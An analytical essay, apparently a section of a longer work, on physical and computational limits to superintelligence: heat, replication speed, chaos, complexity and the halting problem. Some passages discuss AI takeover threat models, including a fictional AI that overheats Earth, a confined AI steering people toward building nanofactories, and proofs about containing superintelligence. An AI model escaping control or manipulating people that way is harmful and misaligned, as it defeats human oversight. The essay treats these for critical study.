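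Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a fictional scenario about an AI called Sable, in which machines overheat the planet. They offer it as an illustration, not a forecast. In The Spectator's retelling, Sable builds tiny factories, solar cells darken the sky, and small fusion generators copy themselves every hour. The oceans boil, and the planet becomes too hot for anything but machines.

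Heating the planet until people can't live on it would take roughly 10<sup>16</sup> watts, about 600 times the power people use now. If a one-kilowatt generator and its copies each copied themselves every hour, their combined output would reach this level in 44 hours. The planet would then take years to warm fully, because the oceans absorb heat slowly.

Boiling the oceans would take much longer. They contain about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> kilograms of water, and heating and evaporating all of it would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> joules. Generators producing as much power as Earth absorbs from sunlight would need about 1,000 years to supply that energy, even if none of their heat escaped into space. Finishing within a year would require about 1,000 times that power.

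There is enough fuel for this. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that fusing all the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in seawater would release 1.6 × 10<sup>31</sup> joules. That energy could boil the oceans more than 4,000 times.

The generators are the doubtful part of the scenario. Companies are still trying to build the first commercial fusion plant, and their designs are large because hot fuel loses heat through its surface, and a small volume has more surface for its size. Nobody has shown that a tiny fusion generator could work, much less that it could copy itself in an hour.

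Solar cells in space would instead cool the ground if they blocked sunlight headed for Earth and released their own heat in space.

The broader claim that an expanding machine civilisation could make Earth too hot for people is consistent with physics. It would take several hundred times today's energy use, from sources that add heat, but the oceans would not have to boil and the machines would not have to copy themselves every hour. Whether machines would have any reason to stop before that point depends on their goals.

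### Heat as a bottleneck for AI

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues that if computing keeps growing exponentially, heat, rather than data or money, will be the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades. The paper treats solar and wind power as thermodynamically safe because they redirect heat that is already part of the Earth's balance, while fossil fuels and fission add new heat. The desert example shows that this overstates the safety of solar power. The paper also warns that added heat could push the planet past a tipping point instead of warming it gradually.

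When AI's waste heat would reach 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs depends almost entirely on how fast its power use grows. If AI used about 20 gigawatts in late 2026 and its use kept growing 1.9-fold a year, as it may have done recently, it would get there in about 17 years. At 15% a year it would take 73 years. The faster rate can't last anywhere near 17 years without building an enormous number of power plants, so electricity supply will limit AI well before the planet's temperature does.

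Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, calculate that energy use growing at 15% a year would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. But 15% is their figure for the growth of AI's electricity use, and they apply it to all human energy use. They estimate that AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. If only AI's electricity use grew at 15% a year, it would take about 82 years to reach even the lower threshold for a runaway greenhouse.

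On the other hand, the boiling point is too lenient a limit. If all energy use did grow at 15%, it would reach the lower runaway threshold in 43 years. Abbot and Malani estimate that this would take about 300 years at 2.3%, a long-run historical average that Murphy uses. They also show that the economy can grow without bringing the threshold closer. Between 1965 and 2020, the world's output per unit of energy rose 1.2% a year. If that continued, the economy could grow 1.2% a year without using more energy.

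Zhu and Zhu hope that AI could offset its own heat by reducing waste elsewhere, for example by planning better routes for cargo ships. They propose comparing the heat from computing with the heat it saves. If one joule of computing saved ten joules of fuel, AI would reduce total heat. This could matter a great deal for the next few decades, but even if AI eliminated all the energy people use today, the saving would be only a sixtieth of the heat that warms the planet by 0.7 °C.

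They also argue that slowing the growth of intelligence would contradict the nature of life, because open systems naturally evolve to use more energy. No law of thermodynamics requires this. The second law doesn't set a rate at which a civilisation must produce entropy.

### Moving computers into orbit

Putting computers in space would keep most of their heat away from the Earth. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a computer there has to radiate all of it. At 27 °C, an ideal surface radiates 459 watts per square metre. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so radiating one gigawatt takes about 1.1 square kilometres of panel. A real panel would need to be somewhat larger, because it would also absorb some sunlight and some infrared from the Earth.

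A hotter panel can be much smaller. At 77 °C, 0.6 square kilometres would be enough to radiate a gigawatt, while at 77 kelvins (−196 °C) it would take 250 square kilometres. The solar panels that supply a gigawatt in orbit would cover about three square kilometres if they turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. Cooling is therefore a serious engineering problem, but not a larger one than collecting the power.

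Some of the waste heat released in low orbit would still reach the Earth. From an altitude of 500 kilometres, the Earth fills a large part of the sky, and roughly a quarter of the heat from a panel held edge-on to it would reach the planet. Higher orbits would reduce this fraction. The heat reaching the Earth wouldn't matter if the total released were a few gigawatts, but it would at 10<sup>16</sup> watts.

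Zhu and Zhu point out that launching the computers also releases heat, so they have to run long enough to give off more heat in space than the launch released on Earth. That probably doesn't take long. A large rocket burns roughly ten kilograms of methane for each kilogram it puts into orbit, which releases about 500 million joules. A satellite that used 100 watts per kilogram would produce that much waste heat in about two months.

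In 2026 such projects were mostly plans. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX had applied to US regulators for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres, citing the transition to a civilisation that uses the whole output of its star. Lonestar Data Holdings, a smaller company, also hoped to use the steady sunlight in space and to cool its machines by radiation. These plans are all far below planetary scale. Moving 10<sup>15</sup> watts of computing into orbit would take about a million square kilometres of radiators, roughly the area of Egypt.

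### Drexler and Smalley on molecular machines

Machines on this scale would need factories to build them. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the most ambitious kind in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and analyzed it technically in *Nanosystems* (1992). In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift and react when they happen to collide. Drexler's factories would instead use what he called mechanosynthesis, in which a tiny arm in a vacuum presses a reactive molecule against the exact spot where it should form a bond.

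Drexler's case starts from the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. It joins small molecules in an order set by a genetic message, so programmable molecular construction is possible. Drexler then calculated whether stiffer machines could do the same with a wider range of materials. Heat makes everything at this scale vibrate, and the typical error in the position of a machine's arm is √(kT/s), where s is the arm's stiffness. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, the error is 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms, so the arm could usually hit the right atom.

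Small arms can also move very fast. If an arm made of four million atoms placed a million atoms a second, it would place its own weight in atoms in four seconds. The rest of the factory, such as supports and equipment for purifying raw materials, would slow this down. *Nanosystems* estimates that a complete production system could double its own capacity in less than 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours).

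Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, objected in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a chemical reaction involves around a dozen nearby atoms, and that a machine would have to control all of them at once. The arms needed to do this wouldn't fit into the space, because they are also made of atoms. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which atoms would stick to the arm that carried them, so it couldn't always release them in the right place.

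Drexler replied that he had never proposed to hold every atom separately. Enzymes and ribosomes don't do this either, yet they control reactions by bringing the right molecules together in the right position. In an exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, so if Drexler's machines used enzymes, they would need water too and couldn't make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler said his machines would use neither enzymes nor water.

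Smalley's objections apply to a machine that can put any atom anywhere, but they don't rule out one that uses a limited set of reactions chosen because they work. In 2003, researchers in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone. Moving one atom slowly in a laboratory is still very far from running a factory, and nobody has built a machine like Drexler's. The dispute is about engineering limits that nobody has measured yet. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become.

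### Are living cells already the best possible machines?

Cannell, who argued that the brain is close to the physical optimum, makes the same claim about cells in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. He writes that cells copy DNA and rearrange matter with nearly the minimum energy, and concludes that no superintelligence will ever build nanotechnology much more energy-efficient than biology.

A rough calculation for DNA partly supports him. A cell uses about 1 electronvolt to add each letter of DNA, roughly the energy from splitting two molecules of ATP, its fuel. Each letter carries two bits, for which the Landauer limit is about 0.04 electronvolts, so the cell uses about 27 times the limit. It needs some of that energy to copy quickly and accurately, so the possible saving is much smaller than the factor of a million in the dispute about brains.

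Cells are less efficient at other tasks. Most plants store only about 1% of the sunlight they receive as chemical energy, while a good solar panel turns more than 20% into electricity. One reader replied to Cannell that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries passengers. Similarly, machines that used more energy than bacteria could still outproduce them if they had more energy available.

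In 2013 the physicist Jeremy England derived a minimum for the heat a self-copying system releases, which depends on how fast the system grows and how durable it is. People have usually read this as a universal link between heat and the speed of copying. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) argues that no such link can exist. England's result compares copying with its exact reverse, in which a copy turns back into its raw materials. Real replicators break down into waste products, which is a separate process and can't show how much heat copying must release. If this is right, the minimum heat has to be worked out from the chemistry of the particular machine.

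### Heat and the spread of self-copying machines

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas examined the fear that tiny machines could turn all living matter into copies of themselves. He estimated that such machines would need about 100 million joules for each kilogram they converted. If they worked slowly enough to add only about 4 °C to global warming, they would take about 20 months to finish.

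The heat formula gives a similar answer. A warming of 4 °C before feedbacks corresponds to about 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> watts of heat. At that rate, the machines could convert 3.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms in 20 months, roughly the mass of everything alive on Earth. To finish in two months, they would have to release heat ten times as fast, at more than half the rate at which Earth absorbs energy from sunlight.

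The heat limit applies only once there are a great many machines. If Drexler's figure of 10,000 seconds per doubling and Freitas's energy figure are both right, each kilogram of machinery would use 10 kilowatts, and 120 million tonnes of it would release heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. One kilogram would grow to that mass in 37 doublings, which would take a little over four days.

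Energy supply would probably stop such growth sooner. Dry plant matter releases about 20 million joules per kilogram when it burns, a fifth of the energy Freitas's machines would need to convert it. The machines would have to get the rest elsewhere, and sunlight delivers energy slowly.

### How fast robot factories could double

Factories made with known technology would copy themselves much more slowly than Drexler's. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect three stages. They think AI systems will first direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the system of robots and factories can copy itself about once a year. In the third stage, nanotechnology might eventually shorten the copying time to days or weeks. They base this estimate on biology and on how quickly production costs have fallen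 in other industries.

Government statistics on what each industry buys from the others lead to a similar figure. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses the US tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. His model replaces human labour with robots and computers and assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. With 2017 production methods, this economy would double its physical output about once a year. If it reinvested only half, its output would double every 20 months.

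This calculation partly answers an objection in Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024). The article points out that robot production can't expand unless mines, transport and the supply of every component expand too, and it predicts that the robot revolution will take "decades at best". The tables already include all these purchases. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in Binder's economy, so even if it became ten times as expensive, it would take up only about a tenth of what the economy produces.

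The article is on stronger ground when it complains about delays, such as waiting for permits. New factories take as little as six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let P be the time a working factory needs to produce its own worth in new factories, and L the delay before a new factory starts work. The growth rate g then satisfies gP = e<sup>−gL</sup>. If output would double every year without any delay, P is 1.44 years:

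| Delay before a factory starts work | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1 year |
| 9 months | 1 year and 5 months |
| 2 years | 2 years |
| 10 years | 4 years and 7 months |

Delays of the usual length slow the growth but don't stop it. Binder also finds that the doubling time is well under two years when he includes construction, though it would be closer to two years if the economy gave up fossil fuels.

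Growth would take longer to get started, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double the first time, and electricity generation about four. In the most comparable past emergencies Epoch AI examined, such as mobilisation for the Second World War, production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. A similar surge would double robot output every 5 to 16 months, depending on the type of robot. That rate is for one product, which, unlike a whole economy, can draw workers and parts from elsewhere for a while.

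All these estimates also assume AI that can do any job a person can, including operating robots. Binder admits that present systems aren't close to this. But he argues that if one task in twenty still needed people, workers could move to it from the other tasks, and output could grow about twentyfold before a shortage of workers limited it.

### Energy as the slowest part of the system

Of the sectors Binder compares in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, energy is the slowest to reproduce itself. A solar power system has to run for some time before it has supplied as much energy as it took to build, and this limits how fast an economy that depends on such systems can grow. Current panels take about a year, largely because manufacturers design them to last for decades.

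A rapidly growing economy could use much flimsier panels. With help from an AI model, Binder designs one on paper that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, lasts a year and resembles the plastic sheeting farmers spread over fields. A complete system with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. After including the factories that make the parts and the time needed to build and transport everything, Binder finds that the energy supply could double in ten days to a month.

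The main constraint is the energy needed to make materials. The best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the thermodynamic minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Even if every material took only the minimum energy, the ten-day energy payback time would fall to just over three days.

Solar-powered molecular factories would face the same constraint, because their batteries would still depend on the strength of chemical bonds and their power lines on the conductivity of metals. Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days for machines so small and local that they need no batteries or power lines. Each square metre of his thinnest panel takes about 4 million joules to make and supplies an average of 40 watts, so the panel alone needs more than a day to generate the energy used to make it. Drexler's three-hour doubling would therefore need another source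 of power or a much thinner panel.

The design uses a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale and a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 10<sup>14</sup> watts, about five times present energy use, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs might not need caesium. Energy is also only one sector, and Binder thinks the long supply chains for chips and robots might grow more slowly. The figure of ten days to a month is therefore the fastest that energy would allow, not a forecast for the whole economy.

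Even on the slower estimates, growth would reach the planet's heat limit within a few decades. If energy use rose in step with output, a world economy powered by fusion or fission that doubled every two years would produce heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight after 12 years and 10% after about 18. An economy that used solar panels on land would have to stop growing before then. By Binder's figures, panels on all the land in the world, which would leave none for farming, would supply about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> watts. If all that land reflected as much light as the desert in the earlier example, the panels would add heat equal to about 4% of absorbed sunlight and warm the surface by about 3 °C before feedbacks.

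## What cannot be predicted or computed

Some limits would remain even if a machine had all the energy, speed and memory it could use. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow until a forecast is worthless. Some mathematical problems would take every known method longer than the age of the universe to solve, and others have no general method of solution. Some facts about the world can be learned only by experiment.

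But a machine rarely needs a perfect forecast or an exact answer. It may be able to steer a system it can't predict, use an approximate solution, or beat a rival who faces the same limits. How well this works depends on the task.

### How errors grow in a chaotic system

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. An error that begins at size δ<sub>0</sub> grows to about δ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>λt</sup> after time t, so it becomes e times larger (about 2.7 times) in each period of length 1/λ. If a forecast is useless once the error reaches size Δ, it lasts for a time

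T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ<sub>0</sub>).

Better measurements extend the forecast very little because its length grows only with the logarithm of their precision. Measuring the starting state a million times more precisely adds about 14 error-growth periods, and a trillionfold improvement adds about 28. Faster computers don't help once the errors in the calculation are smaller than the errors in the measurements.

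How long fourteen periods last depends on the system. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives a period of less than a second for chaotic activity in neurons, so a millionfold improvement would add at most 14 seconds. The churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may also be chaotic, but its period is probably at least 100,000 years, so chaos puts no practical limit on predictions about the mantle.

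### Pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, worked out an example for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, which have a radius of 2 centimetres and are at least 5 centimetres apart. The error grows in three steps:

1. Two possible paths reach a disk a small distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit its surface at slightly different angles. The difference is at least d/R, where R is the disk's radius.
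2. Reflection doubles this difference, so the paths leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other.
3. After travelling the distance L to the next disk, the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart. With these measurements, that is five times the original distance.

After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 240 million. An initial error the width of an atom is now 2.4 centimetres, more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

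Heninger considers this a fundamental limit, because he thinks quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. That is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. The uncertainty principle limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a momentum. Since momentum is mass times velocity, a heavy object can have a very precise position and still have a very precise velocity. For an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second, the smallest possible error at the first disk is about 10<sup>−17</sup> metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. But this adds only ten bounces:

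| Error at the first disk | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 8 |
| Width of an atom | 12 |
| Smallest that quantum mechanics allows | 22 |

Heninger's figure is closer to what an engineer could hope to achieve. At room temperature, heat would randomly move the ball about a tenth of an atom's width between disks, which would end the forecast after 13 bounces. His main point holds even at the quantum limit, where a superintelligence could predict only about 19 more bounces than someone who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre.

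### Weather forecasts and AI

Most meteorologists think detailed weather forecasts can't reach much beyond two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed a deeper reason for the limit. Small-scale errors, such as a misplaced thundercloud, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and they spread to larger scales as they grow.

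If Lorenz was right, each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. These extensions could add up to a finite total, like the ever-shorter doublings in Yudkowsky's example, and then even almost perfect measurements could not extend the forecast beyond a fixed date. Researchers call this limit the butterfly effect. It is stricter than the limit on predicting pinball, where each fivefold improvement in measurement adds one more bounce.

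AI has improved weather forecasts and greatly reduced the computing they need. The new models learn from about 40 years of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, and they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing AI forecasts alongside its physics-based ones. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AI's errors were 5% to 15% lower for forecasts of up to 15 days. Its rain forecasts were as good as physics-based ones made up to a day later. It predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better but tended to underestimate their strength. For forecasts three and four weeks ahead, which still came from the physics-based system, Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* found only a marginally significant improvement.

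Studies disagree about whether AI models, which learn from past weather, are worse than physics-based models at forecasting record-breaking extremes. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that the physics-based models were better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for record heat, using AI models that give a range of possible outcomes instead of a single forecast. *Beyond the record* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for most of the weather variables it examined. The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), AI models that give a single forecast rarely predict records, because their forecasts tend toward the average outcome, but they do better in tests that penalise false alarms heavily.

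These results don't show that AI has overcome the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI models and found that they had difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth of small errors. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced this flaw to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. The paper compared versions of Pangu-Weather, an AI model available with several time steps. The version with one-day steps made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, small errors grew more like they do in physics-based simulations, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The AI models seem to do well partly because they learn the average effect of small processes without simulating each one.

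Vonich and Hakim think the two-week limit may be wrong. They used GraphCast, another AI model, to forecast the weather of 2020 after it had happened, repeatedly adjusting each starting state until the forecast matched the real weather as closely as possible. This lowered the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts retained some skill for 33 days. They take this as evidence that the large-scale atmosphere is predictable for at least that long.

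The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the adjustments used knowledge of the future. In a chaotic model, a tiny change at the start has a large effect later, so the method can steer the model towards a known outcome. Fitting 32 days of weather took adjustments too fine for the model's usual numerical precision. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in time for a real forecast.

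Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth estimated how long a weather forecast could last if the starting state were known perfectly. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Identify a Surprising 129-Day Limit for Predicting the Weather* explains that the only remaining uncertainty would come from tiny random variations brought in by sunlight. Zhang and Toth calculated that these variations would erase all trace of the starting state after about 129 days. On Lorenz's view, however, the butterfly effect would magnify them much sooner. Techno-Science's *La limite de prédiction météorologique serait de... 129 jours* notes that the estimate depends on assumptions about how the variations spread, and that Zhang and Toth want independent researchers to check it.

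Chaos theory limits forecasts of the weather on a particular day, but it allows some averages to remain predictable for much longer. In October 2026, *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* (Paul, 2026) presented another result as a challenge to the theory. According to *氣象預報可在六週前 AI突破混沌理論極限*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網, researchers at MIT and Microsoft trained an AI system to correct errors in ECMWF's forecasts. They reported that it doubled accuracy for weeks two to six and consistently beat forecasts based on the historical average. Forecasts this far ahead usually cover average conditions over a week or more, such as whether it will be wetter than normal, rather than the weather on a particular day.

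### Steering what cannot be predicted

Professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the board. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back. This way they rarely have to predict more than one shot.

A machine that could correct the ball's path often enough wouldn't need to avoid the disks. If it measured and corrected the path to within a tenth of a millimetre at every bounce, the error would grow to half a millimetre by the next disk, and the next correction would reduce it again. The machine could keep the ball bouncing indefinitely this way, although it could predict only about three bounces if it stopped intervening.

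Controlling a chaotic system doesn't always require measuring it. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, a rod that swings from the end of another rod. It usually moves chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. The post also objects that the argument from chaos would rule out human planning too.

A machine can steer a system when it gets frequent feedback and can act before errors become large, as in flying an aircraft or running a factory. Controlling the weather would be far harder, since the machine would need to adjust its interventions daily and have enough influence over the atmosphere. Opponents can also resist being steered. In a comment on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), one reader argued that a small push has little lasting effect on people or machines that keep correcting their own course.

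A machine cannot steer events if it can act only once and must then rely on a long chain of consequences. AI Impacts describes a story in which a confined AI's remark changes someone's tone of voice, which sets off events that end in the construction of deadly nanofactories. No intelligence could plan this in detail, because some link in the chain would almost certainly be chaotic.

Small differences in neural activity grow so fast that even a perfect copy of a brain could stop matching the original within about a second. AI Impacts concludes that a superintelligence therefore couldn't reliably test its arguments on a simulated copy of someone and pick the one that works. This rules out exact control of people, but not ordinary persuasion. Con artists succeed without simulating anyone's brain because people have stable habits and wishes, and a conversation provides feedback every few seconds.

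### Problems that outgrow every computer

A different limit applies even when a machine has all the information it needs. Walsh (2016) pointed out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that even exponential improvements in AI cannot overcome the difficulty of some computing problems. One example is satisfiability, which asks whether any combination of n yes-or-no choices meets every condition on a list, such as "A is yes, or B is no, or C is yes". Checking one combination is easy, but there are 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, so each additional choice doubles the work of trying them all.

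The best methods known for conditions with three choices each need about 1.31<sup>n</sup> steps in the worst case. The table shows the largest problem that two machines could be sure of solving within a year, if each step took one operation:

| Machine | Trying every combination | Using the better method |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer, 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second | 84 choices | 217 choices |
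| Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop | 193 choices | 496 choices |

Lloyd's laptop is more than 10<sup>32</sup> times faster than the supercomputer, but with the simple method that speed lets it handle only 109 more choices. The supercomputer would gain more from the better method than from the laptop's speed. This is a reason to expect more from a superintelligence's new ideas than from its hardware.

Nobody has proved that satisfiability requires exponentially many steps. P is the class of problems that some method can solve in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no such method exists, and therefore that P is not equal to NP, partly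 because decades of searching have failed to find one. If they are wrong, a superintelligence might discover the method and become much better at solving problems.

For some harder problems, mathematicians have proved that no fast method exists. One is working out who would win a chess game with perfect play from any given position, if the board can be any size and no rule limits the game's length. Every method for this, including any not yet discovered, takes exponentially many steps.

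### Approximate answers

These results concern the hardest cases, and real problems are often much easier. Engineers who check computer chip designs routinely solve satisfiability problems with millions of choices, because the problems have structure that software can exploit.

When an exact answer is impractical to compute, a good approximation may be enough. Finding the shortest route through a set of points on a map is NP-complete in its usual yes-or-no form, but fast methods can find a route guaranteed to be within 1% of the shortest. An approximate answer is usually good enough for delivery routes, factory timetables and chip layouts.

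Walsh replied that approximation has limits too. In satisfiability problems where each condition involves three yes-or-no choices, making every choice by coin toss meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a noticeably better result, even when some combination of choices meets every condition.

An approximate answer is useless for some tasks. A 256-digit secret key made of zeros and ones doesn't open a message if one digit is wrong. Trying every key would take Lloyd's laptop about 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> years. A weakness in the cipher could allow a quicker attack, and nobody has proved that the ciphers now in use have none.

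### Why quantum computers probably don't help enough

In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy answered Walsh point by point. He wrote that most limits from computational complexity apply only to current kinds of computer, and that quantum computers, or some undiscovered kind, would avoid them. Few experts on quantum computing would agree. Yampolskiy's reference list includes a 2005 survey, *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains why quantum computers probably can't solve NP-complete problems quickly.

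A quantum computer can put n qubits into a combination of all 2<sup>n</sup> possible answers, but measuring them yields only one answer, at random. To be useful, the computer must first make the wrong answers cancel out and the right one more likely. This is possible for factoring large numbers because the problem has a regular pattern. Factoring is in NP, but most researchers don't think it is NP-complete.

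The best quantum method for searching 2<sup>n</sup> possibilities with no known pattern is Grover's algorithm, which needs about 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>n</sup>. That is far fewer, but the number still grows exponentially. A quantum computer that took a billion steps per second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to find a 256-bit key. Researchers have proved that no quantum method can do substantially better if all it can do is test possible answers. They haven't ruled out a method that exploits hidden structure in NP-complete problems, so there is strong evidence, but no proof, that quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently.

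Aaronson also examined more unusual proposals, such as using soap films. A film between pegs forms a short network, and finding the shortest possible network is as hard as an NP-complete problem. When he tried this with glass plates and soapy water, the film sometimes settled into a longer one. He suggested that physicists might treat the difficulty of NP-complete problems as a principle of nature, like the impossibility of sending signals faster than light.

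### The halting problem and guarantees of safety

Some questions are undecidable, which means that no program can answer them correctly in every case, however long it runs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved this for the question of whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program called H could always tell. A programmer could then write a second program, D, that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H would be wrong about D either way, so H can't exist. A quantum computer wouldn't change this, because an ordinary computer can calculate everything that a quantum computer can, only more slowly.

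In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this result to AI safety by asking whether a program could examine any other program and decide whether running it would harm people. In their proof, they take an arbitrary program and add an instruction to do something harmful once it finishes. If the original program is harmless, the combined program causes harm exactly when the original finishes. A perfect harm-checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

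This proves that no single method can correctly sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless ones. It doesn't prove that every superintelligence is uncontrollable, or that nobody can ever show a particular one to be safe. A similar argument shows that no method can decide for every program whether it will ever print the letter A, yet it is easy to write programs that certainly won't. Engineers have also proved important properties of some complicated software, including a small operating-system kernel called seL4, by designing it with the proof in mind.

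A checker can avoid the theorem by approving only programs it can prove safe and rejecting the rest, including many harmless ones. The proof also relies on the computer having unlimited memory. With finite memory, a program must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state, so the question can be answered in principle, though finding the answer may take far too long.

The practical difficulties are more serious than the theorem. A guarantee would require an exact definition of harm and an accurate model of how a program's actions affect the world, and nobody has either. The proof is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a universal safety test, but it is weak evidence about whether careful engineers could build one safe system. The theorem would also apply to a superintelligence that wanted to be sure its successors shared its goals, so it too would have to choose designs it could check.

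### Walsh and Yampolskiy on the limits of intelligence

Walsh also made a broader "limits of intelligence" argument, that any thinking machine must obey the laws of physics and may run into other limits that arise from complexity itself. He compared these to Dunbar's number, an estimate based on primate brain sizes that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. He saw no reason to think that human intelligence is close to its limit, or that the limit is far above it. In 2016 he expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially.

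Yampolskiy replied that the limits may be too far away to matter, since an intelligence explosion could look unlimited to people even if it eventually stopped. He added that a machine can be superintelligent without solving undecidable problems, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He also speculated that physical constants might change faster than intelligence grows, so a machine would never reach the limits. This last argument is much less convincing, because atomic clock measurements have found no such change.

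How much a superintelligence could outperform people depends on the task. AI Impacts compares three games. Almost everyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better. In chess, computers have been better than the best people since 1997. In pinball, neither people nor machines can predict the ball's path very far ahead. The physical limits on speed and memory are far above what the brain achieves, but we can't infer from them how much a faster mind would gain at a given task.

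### Facts that only experiments reveal

A machine can also lack information that no amount of thinking can supply. Suppose that two theories, A and B, give the existing data D the same probability. By Bayes's rule,

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The first fraction on the right is 1, so the data don't change the odds between the theories. A superintelligence might have good reasons to prefer the simpler theory, but it could confirm the choice only with new observations. Heninger similarly warns that scientists have tested every theory only under certain conditions. In the dispute about weather forecasts, for example, Wei Zhang said that nobody has any experience of how errors smaller than today's would behave, according to SciTechDaily.

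Experiments can also require many people and a long time. If a new drug seriously harms one person in 10,000, researchers have to give it to about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. If the harm takes five years to appear, they have to wait that long, unless they find an earlier warning sign or understand the body well enough to simulate it.

A more intelligent researcher would need fewer experiments. Suppose one chemical in a million has a useful effect, and mixing it with others doesn't hide the effect. Testing the chemicals one at a time would take about 500,000 tests on average. Testing a mixture of half the remaining candidates each time would take only 20, because each result halves the number of possibilities. A superintelligence could also run many tests in parallel.

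Existing data may contain more information than people expect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would require about 10<sup>30</sup> years of data. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day with almost identical weather. AI models learned general patterns instead, and 40 years of data were enough. So it is risky to assume that data can't answer a question just because nobody has found the answer there. But if the data fit two answers equally well, choosing between them requires an experiment.

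### Rivals who face the same limits

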